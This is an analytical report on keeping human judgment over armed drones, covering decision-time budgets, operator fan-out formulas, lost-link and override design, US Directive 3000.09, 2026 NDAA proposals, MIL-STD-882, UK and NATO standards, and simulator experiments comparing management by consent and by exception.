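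Interdependence analysis, the working tool of coactive design, identifies dependencies that the allocation table does not show. The analyst lists the abilities each subtask requires, then assesses how well each party could do the subtask alone and whether the other party's help is necessary or would make the work faster or more reliable. One subtask might be telling an attacking truck from a lost delivery van. The software follows vehicles well but confuses the two types at dusk, while the operator can tell them apart in a good picture but cannot watch every road.

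The operator must therefore see both the image and the software's label, and be able to correct the label so that the drone stops treating the van as a target. The analysis also shows that nobody can do this subtask at dusk if the operator is busy, so the design needs a safe default for that case.

More information does not always help an operator. McDermott and colleagues want displays to show where information comes from and how uncertain it is. But Puscas (2022) warns in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* that displays meant to explain an AI system's reasoning add complexity, which can compromise human control. An operator with a few seconds to decide can use the picture, the reason for the alert and the time remaining, and the rest can go on another screen.

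### A budget of eight seconds

Suppose a truck leaves the road and heads for the gate, and the drone has 8 seconds in which a strike would still stop it short of the people there. The link takes 1.5 seconds, half to send the picture to the operator and half to send the answer back. The operator needs 5 seconds to decide.

1.5 + 5 = 6.5 seconds

Approval leaves 1.5 seconds to spare. Now suppose two trucks approach from opposite sides, each with a drone following it. People can solve only one complex problem at a time (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008, *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*), so the second decision has to wait for the first.

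1.5 + 5 + 5 = 11.5 seconds

The second approval arrives 3.5 seconds too late. A faster link would not fix this, because the two decisions take 10 seconds even with no delay. Earlier detection could, but a truck moving at 15 metres per second covers about 53 metres in 3.5 seconds, so the drones would have to raise the alert that much further out. A second operator could judge the other truck in parallel, provided the two operators have agreed who judges which truck. A better display might shorten the decisions, but each would have to take no more than 3.25 seconds, which leaves little time to look for bystanders.

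Management by exception does not solve the problem, even though no approval has to arrive in time, because finding a reason to object takes as long as finding a reason to approve. The operator would spend 5 of the available 6.5 seconds on the first truck and have 1.5 left for the second.

The judgement could also take place beforehand. *Meaningful Human Command: Advance Control Directives* (Devitt, 2023) borrows from the documents in which patients state what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. Commanders would study the system in simulation, slowing down events too fast for a person to follow, and then authorise particular actions in advance. Devitt offers this as a method and does not set legal limits for any particular weapon. The depot's commander might authorise fire at any vehicle that breaks through a barrier on a closed road. Control would then depend on limits to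 the target and the place, both of which Puscas counts as recognised forms of human control. It would also depend on the barrier to distinguish attackers from other drivers, but a frightened driver could break through it too.

Alternatively, the designers can refuse the task. The drones would engage one vehicle at a time and only watch the other, and the army would protect the gate with concrete blocks. Designers should keep this option open throughout the analysis, because otherwise every shortage of time becomes an argument for removing the person.

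Even the single approval may not arrive in time. Hobbs and Shively report control-link delays ranging from hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds, and at the depot any delay above 3 seconds uses up the margin. The 5-second decision time is also an average. If one decision in ten takes 7 seconds, one approval in ten arrives too late, so the budget should use a slow decision instead of a typical one. The budget also assumes that the operator is already looking at the right drone, which depends on how many others need attention.

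### How many drones one person can handle

Fan-out is the number of vehicles that one person can handle. The basic formula uses two times. Neglect time (*NT*) is how long a vehicle can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (*IT*) is how long the operator needs to restore that performance.

*FO* = *NT* / *IT* + 1

If a depot drone can operate alone for 100 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, one operator can handle 100 / 20 + 1 = 6 drones. While the first drone operates alone, the operator can attend to five others in turn and return to the first just in time, so the planners' six drones seem manageable.

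Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derived an early version of the fan-out formula from the share of a person's attention that one robot demands. Fan-out is the inverse of that share, which here is 20 seconds in every 120, or one sixth. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, reached the form above by counting how many interactions fit into one neglect time. They assumed identical robots with independent tasks.

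In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood divide the time a robot is usefully active by the interaction time. This gives the same answer, six, if the robot keeps working during the interaction. If a depot drone has to stop patrolling for those 20 seconds, it is active for only 100 seconds, and the answer drops to five. The operator can still attend to six drones in rotation, but on average only five are patrolling.

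For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues test whether each robot can wait while the operator deals with the others. Suppose the army has three ordinary patrol drones and adds one with a more delicate sensor, which can manage alone for only 50 seconds. The other three need a total of 60 seconds of the operator's attention, so the team fails the test. Using the average neglect time of 87.5 seconds in the basic formula would have hidden this problem, because it gives a limit of more than five drones.

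The basic formula also assumes the operator is busy every second. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which performance suffered badly once people were busy more than 70% of the time. Six depot drones take up 100% of the operator's time, and four take up 67%.

Cummings and Mitchell's version adds waiting time (*WT*). A drone may wait because the operator is dealing with another one, or because the operator has not noticed that it needs help.

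*FO* = *NT* / (*IT* + *WT*) + 1

Adding 20 seconds of waiting to each interaction means the number of drones one operator can control at the depot falls to 100 / (20 + 20) + 1 = 3.5. In practice, that is three drones, half as many as the planners wanted.

They tested the effect with 12 people who each supervised four simulated armed drones, using one of four kinds of decision support. Including the waits lowered the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%. The smallest drop came with management by exception, which gave the operator 30 seconds to veto. Problems that operators had not noticed caused most of the waiting, 63% in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones. The percentages are rough because only three people used each kind of support, but they suggest that the depot's designers should work on drawing attention to the right drone before making the controls faster.

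The formula counts all waiting as lost operator time. This is reasonable when the operator has failed to notice a problem, but when a drone waits in a queue, the operator is working on another drone, so the formula counts some time twice. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit, and 3.5 is better treated as a reason to doubt that one operator can control six drones than as a precise capacity.

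An operator can also control more drones by commanding them in groups. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, found that operators need group commands to handle large numbers, but that these make single vehicles harder to observe and direct. At the depot, this might be acceptable for moving three drones to another road, but for firing, the operator has to know what each drone is aiming at.

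The planners settle for two operators with three drones each. Each operator then spends 60 seconds in every 120 on routine work, so about half of all engagement requests will arrive during that work. If a request had to wait for a 20-second task to finish, the 8 seconds would often run out, so the request must interrupt the task. The operator still has to switch from one situation to another, which Olsen and Wood count as a separate part of interaction time, and the budget includes only 1.5 seconds for that switch.

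### Changing who is in control

The simplest design fixes the division of work within each phase. At the depot, the operator always approves weapon release. Fixed rules are easy to learn and test, but they cannot relieve an operator who has too much to do.

Under operator-adjustable autonomy, the operator chooses how much to delegate. The operator might draw patrol routes by hand on a quiet night and let the software plan them on a busy one. This keeps the choice with someone who understands the situation, but it also adds a task when the operator has the least time.

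Machine-triggered or adaptive autonomy removes that task. For example, the software might take over route planning when three alerts are waiting. Goodrich, McLain and colleagues suggest in *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams* that changing the type of autonomy during use may help with shifts in workload and surroundings, but this has to be tested in experiments. Designers need to specify what triggers the change, how the operator is warned and how control returns to the operator. If the software takes over at three alerts and hands back at two, control may switch back and forth every few seconds, so the return needs a different threshold, perhaps one minute with no alerts waiting.

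An enemy who learns that three alerts give the software more authority can also cause that change by sending three decoys. The depot's designers therefore let workload change who plans routes, but never who approves a shot.

Each change of control needs a procedure as well as a trigger. The display announces the change, and the old controller stays in charge until the new one accepts. The designers must also specify which settings apply afterwards. At Kanoya, the Reaper's engine responded to a throttle lever that the crew had left at idle. A depot drone keeps its current height, speed and weapon state until the operator changes them.

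### Lost links, overrides and records

Hobbs and Shively warn that no control link is fully reliable, and distinguish the uplink, which carries commands, from the downlink, which reports the aircraft's state. If only the uplink fails at the depot, the operator can see the drone make a mistake but cannot stop it. The drone must therefore check that it is receiving fresh commands, not just that its radio works.

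A half-second gap in commands may not indicate a fault, but ten seconds is far too long for an armed aircraft. The designers set the limit at 2 seconds, after which the drone makes its weapon safe. It goes on circling for 30 seconds in case the link returns, then flies to a holding point, and goes home when its fuel reaches a set reserve. The operator cannot withdraw an approval that is already on its way when the link fails, so each approval expires 2 seconds after it is sent.

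McDermott and colleagues hold that people must be able to stop a process, redirect it, change the level of autonomy or take manual control, because people are accountable for the result. A single stop button cannot provide all of these powers. Manual flying is the least useful of them at the depot. Hobbs and Shively note that delays do most harm under direct manual control. With 1.5 seconds between moving the stick and seeing the result, a pilot is likely to overcorrect. The main override is therefore a "hold fire" command, and a second command makes the drone circle. Neither command can recall a missile in flight unless the army buys one that accepts such an order, so the display must show when it is too late to stop the strike.

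Records should include enough information to reconstruct what the operator knew, not just a list of button presses. The depot's log includes the image on the screen, the software's label, the mode, the current delay and the times each command was sent and received. The drone keeps its own copy for periods without contact. In Williams and Scharre's *Autonomous Systems*, published by NATO, Tom Keeley proposes a way to audit and trace the algorithms inside such machines for testing and accountability. Devitt suggests that logs could condense long uneventful stretches and highlight changes and ambiguities. That would help a commander review a night's patrol, provided investigators can still get the full record.

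### Requirements a tester can check

The analysis now yields contract language. In the table, each vague requirement stands beside one that an engineer can test.

| Vague requirement | Testable requirement |
|---|---|
| A human shall remain in the loop. | The drone shall release a weapon only on an approval for that specific target, which an authorised operator sent no more than 2 seconds earlier. |
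| The operator shall have enough time to decide. | The operator shall have at least 6.5 seconds to decide. In trials, operators shall answer 95% of requests within that time and refuse at least 95% of wrongly flagged vehicles. Unanswered requests shall lapse without firing. |
| One operator shall manage several drones. | One operator shall supervise three drones for four hours, with an average wait for routine attention of no more than 20 seconds. Engagement requests shall interrupt routine work. |
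| The drone shall respond safely to a lost link. | After 2 seconds without a valid command signal, the drone shall make its weapon safe. After reconnection, the weapon shall stay safe until the operator arms it again. |
| The operator shall be able to override the system. | From any screen, one action shall order the drone to hold fire. The order shall take effect within 1 second at a one-way link delay of 0.75 seconds, and shall last until the operator lifts it. |

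A contractor could satisfy "a human shall remain in the loop" by employing someone to press a button every few seconds. The replacement is better but still incomplete, because the operator might approve everything. The second requirement therefore limits errors as well as time, since a time limit alone would reward operators for clicking quickly.

The source of the figures differs from row to row. The 6.5 seconds is calculated from the time budget. The 95% for wrongly flagged vehicles is a decision about how many mistaken approvals the army will tolerate, not a calculated result, and the commander and the lawyers have to answer for it. Safety standards add their own categories for software that controls a hazard.

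A requirement for a neglect time of 100 seconds would be testable, but Olsen and Goodrich observe that a designer can lengthen neglect time simply by slowing the robot down. A contractor could therefore meet the requirement with drones so slow that they miss the trucks. The depot's third requirement avoids this by testing the operator and the three drones together, though it also needs to specify a patrol speed.

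### Estimates made before anyone has used the system

The designers chose 100, 20 and 5 seconds before any operator had used the control station. Olsen and Wood found that estimates made without users can be wrong. They first measured neglect time by placing a simulated robot at random, giving it a goal and timing how long it made progress. The results consistently overestimated neglect time in actual use, because people saw trouble coming and redirected the robot early, or did not trust it to solve small problems and gave it shorter tasks.

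*Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) builds this finding into a new model that separates how long a robot can manage alone from how long the operator thinks it can. The robot's ability sets the upper limit on fan-out, and the actual fan-out falls further below that limit as the two times diverge. In the experiment, the two most common older models both overestimated fan-out, and *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) confirmed the new model's advantage in a different test setting. If wary depot operators check each drone after 50 seconds instead of 100, Cummings and Mitchell's formula gives 50 / 40 + 1 = 2.25, or two drones per operator. Operators' trust in the drones therefore affects the size of the crew.

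The operating environment also affects these figures. When Cummings and Mitchell raised the number of unexpected changes in a session from 7 to 13, drones spent significantly longer waiting in queues and in trouble that nobody had noticed. They advise caution in applying their results to other settings. Dust, darkness and a road full of refugees could each lengthen the depot operator's 5 seconds by an amount that desk analysis cannot determine.

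An enemy has every reason to make several drones need attention at once, which the fan-out formula does not account for because it uses averages and treats the drones as independent. Three trucks arriving together would require 1.5 + 15 = 16.5 seconds from one operator, even though three drones are within that operator's average capacity. The enemy may also jam the link at the same moment, which would prevent any approval from arriving.

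The specification should therefore record the assumptions beside each requirement. Without that record, the programme may keep a requirement after the reason for it has gone. For example, if the first trial shows that a drone can manage alone for only 70 seconds instead of 100, the formula gives 2.75, and the programme has to reopen the requirement for three drones.

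## Official documents: what rules and standards require before fielding

A real American programme starts from rules that the Pentagon has already written, chiefly Directive 3000.09, whereas the depot's planners made their own rule that only a person may approve the release of a weapon. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the directive's 2012 version. It was still in force in mid-2026, when the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) described a Senate proposal to write the directive's review process into law.

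### The design duties in Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's directive requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary defines "operator", "failure" and "operating state", but not this phrase. The Pentagon has kept the wording since 2012. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that the phrase had been central to the American position at the United Nations and that changing it would have been very significant.

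The directive requires judgment, which is broader than control, and the requirement applies to commanders as well as operators. A commander who studies a target for days and then launches a missile that nobody can recall may therefore satisfy it. The depot commander who authorises fire in advance at any vehicle that breaks through a barrier might also satisfy it.

The directive also requires a weapon to complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator. If an armed version of the evacuation vehicle in *Meaningful Human Command* could not reach its commander, it would have to stop the engagement.

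The directive requires the control station to show trained operators which actions they need to take and which the system will take. The station must also give clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive ties these requirements to decisions about engaging targets, so they probably do not cover a throttle-lever rule like the one that left the Reaper's engine at idle at Kanoya.

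The armed services must test each weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and look for unanticipated behaviour. This requirement applies to every acquisition route. "Fielding" includes putting a prototype into operational use, so it covers the wartime prototypes that the Defense Science Board described.

The testing rules also affect how hard it is to change control arrangements later. After initial operational testing, the Pentagon's test director can require extra tests for each new operating state, and a change in how the system moves between states may require operational testing of the whole system again. The handover from computer to pilot when a link returns is one such move, so rewriting that rule might take a programmer a day but then require a new round of trials. Yet the directive also requires a programme to show before fielding that it can reprogram the weapon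 quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive does not cover many unmanned systems, including all unarmed platforms, however autonomous. It also excludes mines, cyber capabilities and munitions that an operator guides by hand. It therefore does not limit which lost-link rule the designers of an unarmed scout drone can choose.

For the weapons it does cover, the category depends mostly on who selects the target. A weapon that selects and engages targets by itself counts as autonomous even under management by exception, where an operator watches and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank is too general. The weapon's software may find, track and rank possible targets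 and even time the shot.

The depot drones fire only at a vehicle the operator has approved, so they are semi-autonomous weapons, which need no senior approval. If the army adopted the advance order to fire at any vehicle that breaks through the barrier, they would become autonomous weapons, because "any vehicle" is not a specific group.

Even then they might be exempt from review. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend an installation with people in it against a time-critical attack, if the targets are equipment ("materiel"). Lawyers would have to decide whether a truck with a driver counts as equipment, and engineers would have to show that the operator can stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". It is doubtful that an operator could do so with eight seconds available and two trucks approaching. Similar exemptions cover the supervised defence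 of crewed platforms and of unmanned vehicles, and the use of non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

All other autonomous weapons need approval twice.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
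| Human judgment | The design includes what commanders and operators will need | Demonstrations show that the interface, procedures and training let them use it |
| Failures | The design makes failures less likely and less harmful | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions |
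| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

Outside the largest programmes, formal development begins after the preliminary design review. By the time the three officials first examine such a weapon, engineers have made a first division of tasks between person and machine. The officials can still refuse the weapon, but the programme then has to redesign it.

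An approved weapon must go through both reviews again if a change to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures takes it outside the original approval. If there is an urgent military need, the reviewing officials can ask the deputy defence secretary to waive the reviews. Even with a waiver, the weapon must still be designed for human judgment.

Part of the directive is also out of date. Its standards for safety and cyber resilience are based partly on the manual for the joint requirements process, which the Pentagon has since moved to end.

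### The Senate committee's attempt at a definition

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to specify what human judgment requires, in its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence policy bill. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the committee had not tried to regulate the field before.

The draft keeps "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". According to the Arms Control Association's summary, a system would have to let operators supervise it and intervene in or terminate its actions. It would also have to include a fail-safe mechanism for manual control, give its controllers adequate monitoring data, and record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would have to keep a repository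 of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

This gives a tester something to look for, such as a working stop command or a log of why the software chose a target. Each programme still has to set its own figures, because data that are adequate for one drone may not be adequate for six.

Manual control is the most questionable item, for the same reasons that led the depot's designers to rely on a "hold fire" command instead.

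The committee took substantial portions of its text from Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026). Kelly's wording on supervising, intervening in or terminating the use of force ends with the qualifier "when appropriate given system design". The qualifier sensibly exempts a homing missile that nobody could recall after launch, but it could also give contractors an incentive to design weapons with no means of intervention.

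Most of the draft follows another bill, Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. That bill would write the directive's two reviews into law, with some changes. The first review would come before prototyping or formal development, when a design is easier to alter, and each verification would remain valid for three years.

The bill also sorts weapons into two "levels of human judgment", but the levels measure danger. Level 1 weapons pose little or no risk to life or safety if they fail, and Level 2 weapons pose a moderate to high risk. A gun that an operator fires remotely and a torpedo that finds its own target could both be Level 2, although the human's role is very different in each.

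Under the Coons and Reed bill, the Pentagon could use a weapon that no operator continuously monitors only if the defence secretary found it safer and more reliable for the purpose than the supervised alternatives. Any congressional defence committee could block its use by objecting within 30 days.

The Pentagon's director of operational testing would do much of the checking. The Arms Control Association points out that the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The committee also recommended a new command for robotics and autonomous systems, whose responsibilities would include joint training and doctrine. This command could settle many of the questions that a concept of operations leaves to each service.

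### The December bill and section 226

A vote to move the Senate draft to the floor failed on 14 July, with 50 senators in favour and 46 against, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026). Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that both chambers released new versions on 8 December. Neither version was law on that date. Smith (2026), in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, wrote that the House text ran to 4,110 pages and that the two chambers appeared to be on different paths.

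The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes section 226, "Operational autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels", in its title on research and testing. Neither that title nor the one on procurement has a section matching the Senate committee's rules on human judgment. The rules could appear in a later title, so their absence from these two does not prove that the negotiators dropped them.

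Section 226 has the same heading as a section in the House Armed Services Committee's earlier draft from May, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. The May version gives the Navy 180 days from enactment to ensure that its unmanned surface vessels can operate autonomously when communications are cut off, weak or intermittent, and when satellite navigation and similar sources of position and time are degraded or unavailable.

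The Navy would have to brief Congress within 270 days on whether the vessels can carry out preauthorised tasks without continuous human control. The briefing would also cover how well the vessels keep to defined behaviour and safety constraints, and whether they can adapt or end a mission within limits that people set beforehand.

The May text applies to vessels already in service as well as planned ones. If the December wording is the same, Congress would be requiring autonomy to be retrofitted across a fleet in about six months. Either the drafters thought control was easy to change, or they did not consider how hard it might be.

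The Senate committee wanted people to be able to intervene, while the House wanted boats that keep working after losing contact with their operators. An armed boat could satisfy both if it kept navigating and searching without a link but could not fire until an operator approved the shot. An enemy could then prevent it from firing by jamming the link. If the Navy would not accept that risk, it would have to define before departure what the boat may attack, and nobody could supervise or stop an attack while the link was down.

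The May draft would also forbid the Navy to accept an unmanned surface vessel until it had certified concepts of operation and employment. Lawmakers rarely make delivery depend on these documents, where decisions about human control ought to begin. But the concepts would need to cover only one combat function, from a list that includes surveillance and logistics. The Navy could therefore accept a vessel with a concept for surveillance alone and arm it later, much as the Air Force armed the Predator.

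Congress itself has sometimes settled a question of control. According to TWZ's *Crew Optional Designs Could Be Barred By Law From Navy's Drone Ship Program*, the compromise text of the previous year's bill barred contracts for one class of drone ship until the Navy certified that the ships would need no support systems for a crew. That requirement rules out a fallback crew before anyone has tested how well the ships operate without one.

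### How MIL-STD-882 sets the amount of checking

Directive 3000.09 leaves much of the engineering detail to other documents. For system safety, it cites MIL-STD-882E, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and amended in 2023. This standard covers every kind of hazard, including those of unarmed vehicles.

An engineer first rates the severity of a hazard's worst credible result. A death or a loss of at least $10 million counts as catastrophic, so the Kanoya crash, at $21.5 million, qualifies on cost alone. The engineer then rates how much control the software has over the hazard. Together, the two ratings give a software criticality index from 1, which requires the most checking, to 5, which requires none.

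| Software's control over the hazard | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: it acts, with no planned chance for anyone or anything to intervene safely | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: it acts, but leaves time for independent safeguards | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant and fault-tolerant: someone or something else must complete the command, and there are independent backups | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
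| 4. Influential: it informs an operator, who need not act on it to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, the programme must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth for safety. Index 2 omits the code analysis, and index 3 also omits the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety tests.

If a depot drone fired on a delivery van, people could die, so the severity of this hazard is catastrophic. The release software cannot fire until an operator approves. If a separate circuit also keeps the weapon safe unless there is a fresh approval, the software is in category 3, and its index in the table is 2.

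Under management by exception, the software fires unless the operator stops it. If the army switches to this mode, the software moves to category 2 and index 1, and engineers must then analyse the code. Removing the operator's veto moves the software to category 1 but leaves the index at 1, so when a mistake can kill, the standard requires the same amount of checking with or without the veto.

The standard requires less checking of software when an operator must approve its actions, on the assumption that the approval is an independent safeguard. At the depot, the operator sees a picture and a label produced by the drone's own software. If the software mislabels the van at dusk and the operator trusts the label, the approval does not catch the error. A cautious engineer would therefore not count the approval as independent and would put the software in category 2. The standard leaves this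 to judgement, and a programme short of money has a reason to count the approval as independent because doing so reduces the checking required.

If a programme skips the work for index 1, it must record the software's contribution as a high risk, and a senior official must then decide whether to accept that risk.

Directive 3000.09 and MIL-STD-882 use "semi-autonomous" differently, which can mislead anyone who reads them together. A weapon that fires unless an operator objects is autonomous under the directive because the machine selects the target, but its software may be semi-autonomous under the standard because there is time to intervene. A contract that uses the term needs to name the document whose definition it follows.

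### British, NATO and human systems rules

Britain's nearest equivalent to the American directive is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers AI throughout defence, whereas the directive covers autonomy in weapons. JSP 936 therefore applies to an unarmed drone that uses AI to recognise vehicles, which is outside the directive's scope. A weapon that runs on simple fixed rules might come under the directive alone.

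JSP 936 implements five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022, on human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm, and reliability. Each defence organisation must appoint a senior officer responsible for its use of AI. This extends oversight to everyday projects, whereas the American reviews cover only a few weapons, at two points. British policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, which is no more exact about the human role than the American phrase "appropriate levels".

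STANAG 4586, a NATO standard for controlling unmanned aircraft, defines five levels of what a control station can do with an aircraft, including one that belongs to another country. At level 1 the station receives the aircraft's pictures and data indirectly, and at level 2 directly. Level 3 adds control of the cameras and other payload, level 4 adds control of the aircraft in flight, and level 5 adds launch and recovery. These levels do not measure autonomy, though they are easy to mistake for levels that do. A station can be at level 5 even if its pilot does all the flying by hand, and a unit that only watches video received directly from a highly autonomous drone is at level 2.

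The NATO standard affects how easily a system can be changed later more than it affects how work is divided between operator and aircraft. It defines common messages, which a module specific to each aircraft translates into that aircraft's own commands. An air force can then replace a control station without rebuilding the aircraft, so it depends less on the original contractor. However, a new station cannot give the operator a veto if the aircraft's software has no point at which to receive one.

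Pentagon Instruction 5000.95, issued in 2022, covers human systems integration, the discipline that makes operators part of the design. It requires programme managers to plan for human factors engineering, staffing, the skills of the people available, training, safety and health, living conditions, and protection and survival. It also applies to unarmed systems. If the depot programme had followed this instruction, it should have discovered early that six drones need two operators. But the instruction does not specify how many drones one person may supervise or which decisions must stay with a person.

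### Talks at the United Nations

No treaty sets a specific standard of human control for autonomous weapons, though the existing law of war applies to them. States have discussed such a standard for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as blinding lasers. The convention's group of government experts has been drafting elements of an instrument without deciding whether it would be a binding treaty or a political declaration. The group works by consensus, so a single state can hold up a text.

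In November 2026 the convention's review conference extended this work to 2028 but did not decide whether any instrument would be legally binding. A weapon that enters development now could reach the field before states agree on an instrument. Its developers have to rely on national rules and the general law of war, and those who hope to sell abroad might sensibly keep records and controls that go beyond their own country's minimum.

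### Flexible wording or fixed requirements

The main dispute about all these texts is whether to keep the word "appropriate". Supporters argue that weapons differ too much for a single rule. A ship's gun may have seconds to stop a missile, while planners may study a fixed compound for days before a strike. A law that required an operator to approve every shot would make the ship's defence too slow to work, and one loose enough for the ship would demand too little of the people planning the strike. Technology also changes faster than laws do. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, accepts that people disagree about what an autonomous weapon is but wants the Pentagon to update its definitions instead of starting again.

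Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns against autonomous weapons, accepts that the directive's wording recognises the value of human judgment, but complains that the Pentagon missed a chance in 2023 to clear up the ambiguities in the 2012 version. For engineers, the problem is that nobody can test for an "appropriate" level of human judgment. Two review panels could approve opposite designs, and a contractor could argue that almost any arrangement qualifies. Officials under pressure to field a weapon quickly would find it easy to call whatever they have appropriate.

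Fixed requirements also have weaknesses. Designers build to whatever the text measures, so if a law required a stop button, contractors would supply one whether or not an operator had time to press it. A single minimum decision time would suit some conditions and not others.

It is probably better to keep the general principle in policy and require every programme to turn it into figures before its first review, using the kind of analysis that gave the depot its 6.5 seconds. The directive already contains a version of this. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for concrete, testable requirements for the parts of these weapons that do not use AI, and has that official work with the Pentagon's AI chief on requirements for the ethical principles that govern the AI. But it does not require that reviewers see such figures for human judgment itself. The law could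 still set a few requirements for every weapon, such as a record of who approved what.

Directive 3000.09 requires three senior officials to approve certain weapons before fielding. It does not record how many weapons they have reviewed, how often the deputy secretary has waived a review, or whether a review ever led engineers to change a control station.

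## Laboratory experiments: how autonomy and interface design affect operators

Directive 3000.09 requires a programme to demonstrate that operators can exercise judgment through its control station, but it does not specify which designs help them do so. Researchers have compared designs in simulators for more than twenty years. Participants sit at a mock control station and supervise simulated drones while the experimenter varies one feature, such as whether the software waits for approval. The computer records their speed and errors, and they complete questionnaires about how hard they found the work and how much they trusted the machine.

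### Consent against exception

In 2002 Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared manual control, management by consent and management by exception in an experiment with twelve participants. Each participant flew nine trials, one for every combination of the three arrangements with one, two or four drones. The automation was always right for one group and right 95% of the time for the other. Bray-Miners, Ste-Croix and Morton (2012), who describe the experiment in *Human–Robot Interaction Literature Review*, do not say whether the participants were military operators.

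Under consent, operators ran missions more efficiently, caught more of the decision aid's mistakes and had fewer hits on their drones than under either alternative. They found manual control the least work when supervising one drone, presumably because handling the software's proposals was itself a task, but the most work when supervising four. The less reliable automation lowered mission efficiency but had no clear overall effect on the other performance scores.

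Twelve people split between two reliability levels is a small sample, and a larger experiment found fewer differences between consent and exception. Liu, Wasson and Vincenzi (2009) had 60 people check targets that software had picked out in drone images. Each person used either consent or exception with one, two or four drones, so only about ten people worked under each combination. According to Bray-Miners and colleagues, people processed images faster under consent, but no other measure differed significantly between the two arrangements. Supervising four drones instead of two made people slower and less accurate under both arrangements. Liu's team suspected that their trials were too short and their measures too coarse to detect more differences.

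The most detailed comparison comes from Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*. They analysed results from 41 volunteers aged 18 to 40, more than half of whom had never flown a drone. In each five-minute mission, four simulated drones flew themselves along different routes and photographed possible targets. The volunteer had to make sure each target was correctly labelled as friendly, enemy or neutral, and then pick the enemy-free route for a supply convoy.

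Each participant labelled targets under four arrangements. Under manual control, the participant worked unaided. Under advice, a message suggested a label. Under consent, the software preselected a label and the participant confirmed or changed it. In the last arrangement, the software filed the label itself and the participant could correct it afterwards. Rebensky and colleagues call this "veto", although the participant could not stop the software before it acted.

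| Average result | Manual | Advice | Consent | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload score | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Distress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| People who chose a wrong route | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Rated effectiveness, out of 5 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

Accuracy was higher, and workload and stress were lower, under consent and after-the-fact correction than under manual control or advice. Consent and after-the-fact correction did not differ significantly from each other on these measures. In every mission, the drones flew past two targets without detecting them, and in every arrangement except manual control the software also mislabelled two. Operators corrected the fewest wrong labels, and found the fewest missed targets, under after-the-fact correction, where the software recorded its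 labels without asking first.

The accuracy scores therefore need careful interpretation. By the paper's count, the software missed two of 26 targets and mislabelled two of the 24 it found. If the score covered all 26, a volunteer who did nothing in the last arrangement would have had 22 right, or about 85%. On that basis, the volunteers' supervision added roughly four percentage points.

Under both advice and consent, the person saw the software's opinion and had to confirm a label, but under consent the label was already in the box. That small change cut workload and raised accuracy, perhaps partly because people tended to accept what was there. Accepting the default worked well with software that labelled 92% of targets correctly. With a classifier that confuses trucks and vans at dusk, like the one on the depot's drones, the same habit would lead people to approve wrong labels.

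*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) reports an experiment in which a person in the role of pilot tracked a target and did a separate monitoring task. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, but the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. People responded faster in the monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation. The paper concludes that performance alone is reason enough to leave weapon release to pilots, apart from any ethical or legal reasons. A faster response time on one task is weak support for such a general principle, but it does contradict the assumption that keeping a person in the decision always slows the work down.

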